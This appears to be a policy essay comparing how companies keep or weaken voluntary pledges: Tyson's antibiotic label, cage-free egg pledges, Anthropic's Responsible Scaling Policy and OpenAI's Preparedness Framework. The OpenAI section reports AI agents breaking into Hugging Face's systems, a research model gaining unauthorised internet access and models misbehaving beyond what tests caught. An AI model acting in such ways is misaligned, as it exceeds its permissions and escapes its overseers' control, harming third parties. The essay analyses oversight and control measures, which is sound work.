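Tyson said it was following current science. In a statement quoted in Food Processing's *Tyson Alters Antibiotics Strategy, Labeling* (2023), it argued that "arbitrary reduction targets" did not serve the health of people, animals or ecosystems. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the timing, because everyone involved in the 2008 lawsuit already knew that doctors don't use ionophores. Financial pressure may explain it better, since Tyson had cut its sales forecast for the year by $2 billion to $3 billion in May 2023, according to ESM Magazine's *Tyson Foods to drop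 No Antibiotics Ever label on some chicken products*.

Tyson could not safely have gone back to ionophores in secret. Chicken from birds that ate them cannot be sold under the "ever" label, and Perdue and Sanderson had shown that competitors would sue over a false claim. Changing openly meant little more than a new label and some bad press. As the decision rule would predict, the heavy penalty for cheating kept the label accurate but did not stop Tyson from dropping its promise.

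### How much the weaker standard gives up

The weaker standard probably keeps most of the public health benefit, because it still bans the drugs that patients need. It may also be better for the birds. Under the stricter standard, a farmer who treats a sick flock can no longer sell it as antibiotic-free, and so has a reason to delay treatment. Chick-fil-A's new policy lets suppliers treat sick flocks with drugs meant only for animals, according to CIDRAP's *Chick-Fil-A to modify its policy on antibiotic use*.

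The original promises seem to have done some good. Food Safety News' *Tyson Foods to remove No Antibiotics Ever label by end of year* (2023) credits Tyson's 2017 decision and similar ones by other companies with contributing to a significant fall in poultry farmers' use of medically important antibiotics. But regulators were restricting the same drugs at the time, so the companies' decisions were not the only cause. Going back to ionophores, which are not medically important, need not reverse that fall.

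Some customers still lost something, because they wanted chicken without any drugs, and a few threatened a boycott when Chick-fil-A changed its policy. Whether people call the change a correction or a broken promise depends on what they think the promise was for. People disagree about Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy for the same reason.

### The cage-free pledges and how to count them

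A battery cage gives a hen less space than a sheet of paper. Between 2015 and 2017, campaigners persuaded more than 300 American food companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, mostly by 2025. In *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?*, Bollard (2019) estimated that these companies' eggs came from more than 240 million hens and that the change would cost the egg industry 7 to 9.5 billion dollars. Bollard managed farm-animal welfare work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and supported the campaigns. The grocery chains Kroger, Albertsons and Supervalu made the promise in March 2016 (Fortune, 2016).

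The highest published success rate comes from the campaigners themselves. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups, found that companies worldwide had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2024, according to Ethical Marketing News' *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* (2025). The rate was 96 percent in Europe and 77 percent in North America. The coalition classes companies that publish nothing as "not reporting" and keeps them in the total, as its *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) explains. A company therefore can't improve the rate by staying silent, unlike firms with emissions targets when researchers looked only at reported outcomes.

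The 92 percent figure still makes the industry's record look better than it is. It gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as Walmart. When Betts (2025) posted the result on a forum, a commenter noted that the figure would overstate progress if the companies that use the most eggs kept fewer of their promises. The figure also leaves out every pledge with a 2025 deadline, including those of most big American grocers.

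The Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare, which rates 149 large food companies worldwide, gives a much less favourable picture. Of the companies that use eggs, 69 percent have promised to go cage-free and 18 percent have fully done so, according to FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns*. If both percentages cover the same companies, only about a quarter of those that made the promise have finished. Some of the others have later deadlines, and a multinational counts as unfinished if it still buys caged eggs in even one country.

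Government figures on hens don't depend on companies' assessments of their own progress. USDA (2026) estimated that 148.8 million American hens were cage-free in June 2026. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) reported 312 million hens laying eggs for eating on 1 July, so about 48 percent were cage-free, up from 6 percent in 2014. But companies had promised to free more than 240 million hens from cages. Even if every cage-free hen supplied a company with a pledge, those companies would have delivered at most about 62 percent of what they promised.

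### Who missed the deadline

Supermarkets sell more than half of American eggs and account for most of the shortfall. The table combines figures from Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) and from two campaign groups, Mercy For Animals (*Ten Years After Their Promises, Canada's Biggest Food Companies Are Still Failing*, 2026) and The Humane League (2026).

| Retailer | Position in the United States in 2026 |
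|---|---|
| Costco | 85 percent cage-free |
| Walmart | 27 percent cage-free |
| Target | New deadline of 2030 |
| Kroger | Aims for 70 percent by 2030, with no date for the rest |
| Ahold Delhaize (Food Lion, Stop & Shop, Giant) | New deadline of 2032 |
| Albertsons, Aldi, H-E-B, Wegmans | No public figures on progress |

Companies that use eggs as an ingredient did better. McDonald's, Starbucks, Hershey, Danone and Campbell's all reached 100 percent cage-free eggs. But three other manufacturers, Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood, removed their cage-free policies, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026).

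Some multinationals kept the cage-free promise only in the West. Unilever reports 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, is 7 percent. It has said it will end its global commitment. In September 2026, Kraft Heinz limited its commitment to North America and Europe. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release about a campaign against ten such companies, notes that Unilever and Kraft Heinz both call North America and Europe their "biggest markets."

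### Bird flu and the price of eggs

Companies that missed the deadline often blame bird flu, which killed 151.2 million American laying hens. Retail egg prices rose to about $5.90 a dozen in 2025. When Ahold Delhaize postponed its deadline at the end of 2024, it cited short supply and high prices, as well as weak customer demand. Chick-fil-A's egg pledge is due at the end of 2026, and the company now calls its chances of meeting it "uncertain" for similar reasons, according to Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*. Chick-fil-A doesn't disclose what share of its eggs is already cage-free.

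Avian flu can justify some delay, but hardly seven years. By April 2026 the average US egg price was back down to 2.25 dollars (The Poultry Site, *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses*, 2026). In early 2025 the disease killed 12.3 percent of caged hens and 7.8 percent of non-organic cage-free hens (USDA data in Farm Action, *How USDA’s Egg Prices Data Exposes the Pitfalls of Corporatized Production*, 2025), though at other times it hit cage-free farms harder. The cage-free flock grew by 16 percent in the year to March 2026 (Agri-Pulse, *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases*, 2026). Costco faced the same outbreak and sells mostly cage-free eggs.

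Production cost does not seem large enough to explain the delay either. According to Vox, a cage-free egg costs about 1.6 cents more to produce. The Humane League estimates that Kroger sells 4.3 billion eggs a year, so switching all of them to cage-free would add about $69 million to yearly production costs. The actual increase would be smaller because some of those eggs are already cage-free.

The main cost to a grocer of dropping caged eggs is probably competitive. Bollard suggests that supermarkets sell caged eggs at little or no profit to attract shoppers, and charge much more for cage-free eggs to people willing to pay. A grocer that stopped selling caged eggs could no longer do this, and might lose customers to supermarkets that still sold them. McDonald's doesn't face the same problem, because its customers don't choose between two kinds of egg when they buy a breakfast sandwich.

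### Campaign groups as enforcers

No contract binds these companies, so campaign groups do most of the enforcement. They track companies' reports, publish the names of those that miss deadlines, and then focus on a few targets. After Marriott and Hilton fell short of earlier pledges, The Humane League campaigned against them and obtained broader pledges with tighter schedules, according to Bollard. The cage-free share of eggs sold by Costco rose from 26 percent in 2015, during the major campaign against the company, to 89 percent four years later.

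The campaign against Ahold Delhaize tested whether such campaigns still worked after 2025. For about a year, several groups protested at its headquarters near Amsterdam and ran Super Bowl advertisements in New England. In March 2026 the company agreed to targets every two years, annual progress reports and shop signs identifying cage-free cartons. Josh Balk, whose organisation helped lead the campaign, told Vox this was "the strongest policy of any conventional grocery store in the country."

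But Ahold Delhaize kept 2032 as its new deadline, so the campaign made the delayed promise easier to check without restoring the original one. Interim targets also don't guarantee that a company will convert on time. In 2019 Bollard had praised Ahold Delhaize for promising to convert four of its American chains by 2022 and the last two by 2025, but the company still postponed its deadline. The new targets will probably matter only if campaigners are ready to act when the company misses one.

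Campaign groups have small budgets and can't fight every company this hard, so they rely on each campaign to frighten other companies. *Some good news*, a forum post about the agreement, says other companies were watching to see whether they would have to follow. In May, The Humane League began a campaign against Kroger and cited Ahold Delhaize's plan as an example.

Naming companies is cheaper, but it depends on clear information. In January 2026, Open Wing Alliance (2026) listed Shake Shack among restaurant companies that had missed their 2025 deadlines without publishing proof of success. Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* lists Shake Shack among the chains that had met their goals. One list may cover only its American restaurants and the other its restaurants worldwide, but a customer could hardly tell.

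### What state laws added

California, Massachusetts and several other states now require eggs sold there to be cage-free, whatever the seller has promised. A USDA report expected such laws to cover nearly 25 percent of Americans by 2026, according to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*. If people in those states eat an average number of eggs, supplying them takes about 78 million hens, roughly half the country's cage-free flock. Some of those hens would have been cage-free without the laws, so 78 million is an upper estimate of the laws' own effect.

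Bans on selling eggs from caged hens make some companies' progress look less voluntary. Walmart's cage-free share of 27 percent is barely above the share of Americans who live under a ban, so the law could account for most of it, depending on where Walmart sells its eggs. In Canada, where the American laws don't apply, Walmart is at 9 percent and Costco at 22.6 percent, though cage-free eggs are also scarcer there, which may explain part of the gap. Europe's ban on battery cages, which took effect in 2012, still allows larger "enriched" cages, as Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes.

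Many of the same groups worked for both the campaigns and the laws, so it would be unfair to treat one as an alternative to the other. A law also makes the remaining promises cheaper to keep, since farmers who convert their barns to supply California can supply other states too.

### Why the outcomes differed

Tyson could switch to a cheaper standard that still served the main purpose of its promise. Enriched cages were a possible compromise for egg buyers, but campaigners reject them as a loophole, so grocers weakened their promises by changing the date or the percentage. Hens lose more from this than patients probably lose from the chicken companies' change to their antibiotic promises. If Kroger stops at 70 percent cage-free, the hens that lay the other 30 percent of its eggs stay in cages and get no benefit.

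The two promises also differ in how easily a farmer can go back. A chicken farmer can return to ionophores by changing the feed for the next flock. An egg farmer who has paid for cage-free barns has spent most of the money and would have to pay again to put cages back. This may be why the cage-free flock kept growing after so many buyers had postponed their deadlines. Bollard reported in 2019 that some farmers were installing "combi" systems, which can switch between caged and cage-free housing if buyers change their minds.

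## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) alone, much as Tyson wrote its promise about antibiotics. It can change the policy whenever its board agrees, and has done so eight times since September 2023. The most disputed revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. On the same day, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic kept those limits and suffered for it, so it held to one costly promise in the same year that it dropped another.

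### The 2023 policy

Anthropic was the first developer to publish an AI safety framework, and 11 others had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund that the research organisation GovAI published. Anthropic's policy was meant for dangers that did not exist yet. Language models in 2023 were mostly chatbots, and nobody knew when one might be able to help build a weapon.

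Anthropic therefore wrote rules in if-then form. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would apply stricter safeguards. These were meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

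These rules implied that Anthropic would have to pause training if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

The 2023 version had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

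### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the escape clause so that an ordinary competitor could trigger it. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It promised that in that case it would press the American government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a clause about rivals the following year. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's clause, which sat in a footnote, made all of its commitments conditional in principle. Many people still believed that the pause was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

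The same revision loosened the rules on testing. Anthropic reported that it had broken the letter of its policy in a few ways during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show that a model was below the threshold by the sixfold safety margin the policy required. Anthropic then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

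These were small failures, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them, since most firms that missed their emissions targets didn't mention it. But in at least two of the cases, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it had done. It said that rushing tests made them worse and that nobody could yet predict a safe margin with confidence. Both points are plausible, but they also mean Anthropic had promised more precision in the 2023 policy than it could deliver.

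In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split its threshold for AI research into two. It also abandoned a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by the time it had a model that required ASL-3, which it did two months later. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels.

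On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised the policy to narrow the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic declared the standard in force later that month.

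Anthropic defends the May change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It says that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that these people would be more likely to get one by tricking the public version than by theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in March, when it left the stricter wording in place. The security standard it met in May was weaker than the one it had promised two weeks earlier, so this part of the policy counts as slightly diluted.

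### The ASL-3 safeguards

Even so, the safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 were substantial. Under plans it had described the previous October, classifiers, which are smaller AI models, would read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appeared and block dangerous content. Other models would review conversations afterwards, and staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts used to get round such protections. To protect the model's weights, more than one person would have to approve access to them, staff computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

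Anthropic turned these safeguards on without being certain that it had to. It says that some models had clearly come close to a threshold but might not have passed it, and that it acted cautiously in such cases. This is the best evidence that the policy affected the company's actions, because Anthropic could easily have used the uncertainty as an excuse to wait. Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers.

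The cost of the safeguards is harder to estimate. Anthropic calls the costs "reasonable" but gives no figure in its account of the policy. Classifiers need computing power and presumably block some harmless questions. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, emphasises that the protections took a lot of effort. But Anthropic kept releasing models throughout, and some competitors introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. ASL-3 was therefore a costly measure that Anthropic kept, but it never required the company to stop while its competitors went ahead.

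### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. The table compares its main provisions with those of version 2.2, mostly following Williams and Freund.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, subject to the escape clause | Removed as a general undertaking |
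| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards once models are capable enough | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A case showing that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended for the whole industry and at a higher threshold |
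| Later capability levels | Safeguards specified two levels ahead, though partly undefined | Safeguards specified for the next level only |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | New category, with monitoring described in public reports |
| Goals | No roadmap | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, not binding |
| Reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
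| External review | Input from outside experts | Public review, required only in limited cases |

The most important line Anthropic removed was the opening description in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections, a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures.

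The Risk Reports cover more than the documents developers usually publish with a new model. Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. The reports also cover some models that only its staff use. If Anthropic believes a model is dangerous, it has to say so, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it wants to go ahead mainly because competitors pose the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's governance, must both approve.

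The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an expert couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions.

The policy retains some promises to delay in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to do the same but won't necessarily delay.

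Neither promise to delay applies in a close race against at least one careless competitor. Anthropic thinks this situation is likely, and it is also the one in which pausing would hurt the company most. The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to relax them if others were careless. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen only if others are careful or far behind.

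### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped while competitors continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The distillers who made a similar argument in 1996 had already been losing customers for 17 years. Anthropic writes that its own scenario "has not yet arisen," and it withdrew the promise before the promise had required a pause.

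The widened escape clause already dealt with careless competitors, so it isn't obvious why Anthropic also needed to remove the pause. Williams and Freund reasonably argue that to use the clause, Anthropic would have had to claim that its model added little to the risk others already posed, and that it would have had an incentive to claim this even when it was false.

Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Once Claude began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the uncertain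 evidence persuaded hardly any of them.

The difficulty of telling whether a model is dangerous is a good reason to expect thresholds to be less useful as a warning to others. It is a weaker reason to drop a commitment to pause, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous might be expected to take more care.

Anthropic also argues that no single company could build the strongest safeguards. It cites the research organisation RAND, whose highest security level, SL5, is designed to withstand the most capable intelligence agencies. RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. But Anthropic turned the level below, SL4, into a recommendation for the industry. RAND's judgement shows that a future promise to reach SL5 would have been impossible to keep, but not that the promise to reach SL4 was.

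Finally, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, since reaching one could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold for AI research, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

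Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, thinks such specific commitments are a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. He acknowledges that moving away from an implied promise to pause is the biggest change in version 3.0. He also doubts that sufficient regulation is coming, and without it the problem of competitors is harder to solve.

### The critics

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that if Anthropic wasn't going to keep its promise, it was right to announce the change. But he objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it makes future agreements between developers and governments harder. In his second post on the revision, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments," because Anthropic can change it at any time.

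Williams and Freund began with a similar view and became more favourable as they studied the details. They worry that without the pause Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke an explicit promise would attract public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas one that admitted a high risk in a report and justified going ahead would attract much less. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. They expect some competitors to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adopting Risk Reports.

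They were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they prefer an honest policy to one the company would ignore when it mattered. They also value the new information about models that Anthropic uses internally, since a model can be dangerous before any customer has access to it.

Williams and Freund's most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. It could have set a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every model above a certain level of capability. It is hard to blame competitors for the absence of such promises, because they would cost far less than a pause. Williams and Freund also think that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation.

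### The later versions and the November threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, tightening it in some ways and loosening it in others. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. This gave the trust more power over the reports, but not over the company as a whole. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's share-offering documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

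Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report. But it also narrowed access to the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

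The July version also redefined the threshold for AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. Progress at a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if it was far faster than it would have been without AI, because Anthropic wanted to identify when acceleration becomes self-reinforcing.

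It was soon unclear whether Anthropic had already passed this point. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the company's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

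On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share-offering documents. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Two weeks earlier, it had stated in the same documents that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

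Under version 3.4, this commits Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and publish what it finds subject to external review. It had already finished one of these projects early. By October it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks that it judged as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

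The stronger measures for this threshold are only recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them unilaterally. They include SL4 security and protection against malicious employees, including the chief executive. They therefore cover the insiders whom Anthropic excluded from its own security requirements in May 2025.

External review has also been only partly public. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its broad conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the most important question in the policy.

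### Repeal, dilution or correction

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and its remaining promises to delay apply only in unusual situations. It weakened the rest of the framework by turning future requirements into recommendations, but it kept the ASL-3 safeguards and began publishing more.

As with Tyson's promise on antibiotics, whether the revision was also a correction depends on what the promise was for. If the RSP was meant to stop Anthropic from building a model it couldn't make safe, version 3.0 gave up the part that did this, but it may be an improvement if the RSP was meant to give the world reliable information about the danger.

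The November declaration supports both readings. Anthropic used a forecast to announce that it had met a major threshold, when it could have waited for clearer evidence. Under the old policy, it would have had a strong reason to wait. But the announcement was easier to make because it triggered few requirements. By contrast, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, stop, or invoke the escape clause.

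Three weeks later Anthropic did slow down. It delayed training its next model and put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It also began waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

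These steps are evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because it would never accept a delay. But Anthropic chose the length of each delay, and no rule requires it to delay again. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days he has adopted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, regards 14 days as hopelessly inadequate.

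In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic made another promise, to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are now at work but haven't received full access, because developers want to protect their commercial secrets.

### The limits on military use

Anthropic's usage policies bar customers from using Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company asked the Pentagon to assure it that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. When Anthropic did not give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that might compromise military systems.

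The government issued two designations under separate laws, and courts have reached different conclusions about them. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

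The argument about competitors applies to these limits too. If Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, a less scrupulous developer can take the contract, and the military may end up with an unrestricted model. Anthropic accepted that risk here but not with the pause, so the argument can't fully explain its decision about the pause.

The difference in cost probably explains more. Losing the Pentagon and some of its contractors reduces Anthropic's revenue, but the company can still train models and sell them to everyone else. According to figures Mowshowitz gives, its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. A long pause would have put Anthropic's whole position in the AI race at risk, including the customers and researchers who come to it for the best models.

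The limits were also easier to define. Anthropic could see whether a contract allowed autonomous weapons, while its own experts couldn't agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. It would also have been hard to give way discreetly, because Hegseth had set a deadline in public. Customers, employees and journalists would all have known that Anthropic had yielded to a threat. With the pause, Anthropic could choose when to withdraw it and offer new reports and goals in exchange.

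Keeping the limits also brought some private benefit. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of one responsible practice, and he has cited the clash with the Pentagon as evidence that the company will accept losses for its principles, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The soy traders, whom a government also punished for keeping a promise, had less to gain in this way because few consumers know who traded the soy in their food.

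The two promises were not tested in the same way, however. The Pentagon forced Anthropic to either drop its limits or accept a penalty. Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and keeping up with its competitors, because it removed the commitment to pause before that choice arose. The dispute shows that Anthropic will give up a customer for a principle, but it is weaker evidence about whether the company would give up its place among the leading developers.

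## Commitments by OpenAI and other AI developers

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 because it thought its safeguards weren't good enough. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause in such cases, and OpenAI didn't know whether its competitors would pause too. But both pauses came after OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions, and the company has taken some of its other promises less seriously. There is less evidence about Google, Meta and xAI, and most of it comes from studies that score many companies at once.

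### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) reported in October that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, and it published the first version in December. The framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act without human control. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical on each risk, taking safeguards into account. It would release a model only if no rating was above medium, and it would stop developing any model with a critical rating.

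The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions and can delay a release over safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025).

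The revision gave OpenAI's leaders more discretion. Under the 2023 version, a model's rating determined whether the company could release it, whereas under the new version leaders decide which safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. The revision was a fairly mild dilution, because OpenAI had always assigned the ratings itself.

The revision also added an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Having to announce a retreat makes it more embarrassing, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the other conditions. Anthropic had widened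 its own escape clause six months earlier, so each company could now, in principle, loosen its safeguards if the other did.

In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

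### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The table shows what OpenAI stopped afterwards. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for its results and learns to do whatever raises the score. The table is based on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and, for September, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

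| When | What OpenAI stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the break-in | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Resumed case by case, with many still waiting on 18 August |
| Summer, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer, announced on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the announcement |
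| From 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a smaller case. The company had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks because it behaved badly in ways that the usual tests had missed.

OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research but doesn't put a price on them. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This may matter more in the long run than the pauses, because it continues for as long as the monitoring does. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a company essay that says the September pause did real harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Outsiders can't check either claim, but a company racing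 its competitors plainly loses something when its best models are idle for 11 days.

The framework may have contributed to the summer's restrictions. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The April 2025 rules require safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI had grounds to hold back Astra's training. But the company had begun stopping research immediately after the break-in, which it cites as its other reason for slowing down. It also says it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework. The September pause also followed a failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

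These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay that no law requires, but a company might accept such a delay out of self-interest. Another break-in could have brought more lawsuits and further damaged OpenAI's reputation, so the private benefit of stopping in the decision rule was unusually high. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. California also sued it in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

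OpenAI seems to have been less cautious before the break-in. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before it. In company emails, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

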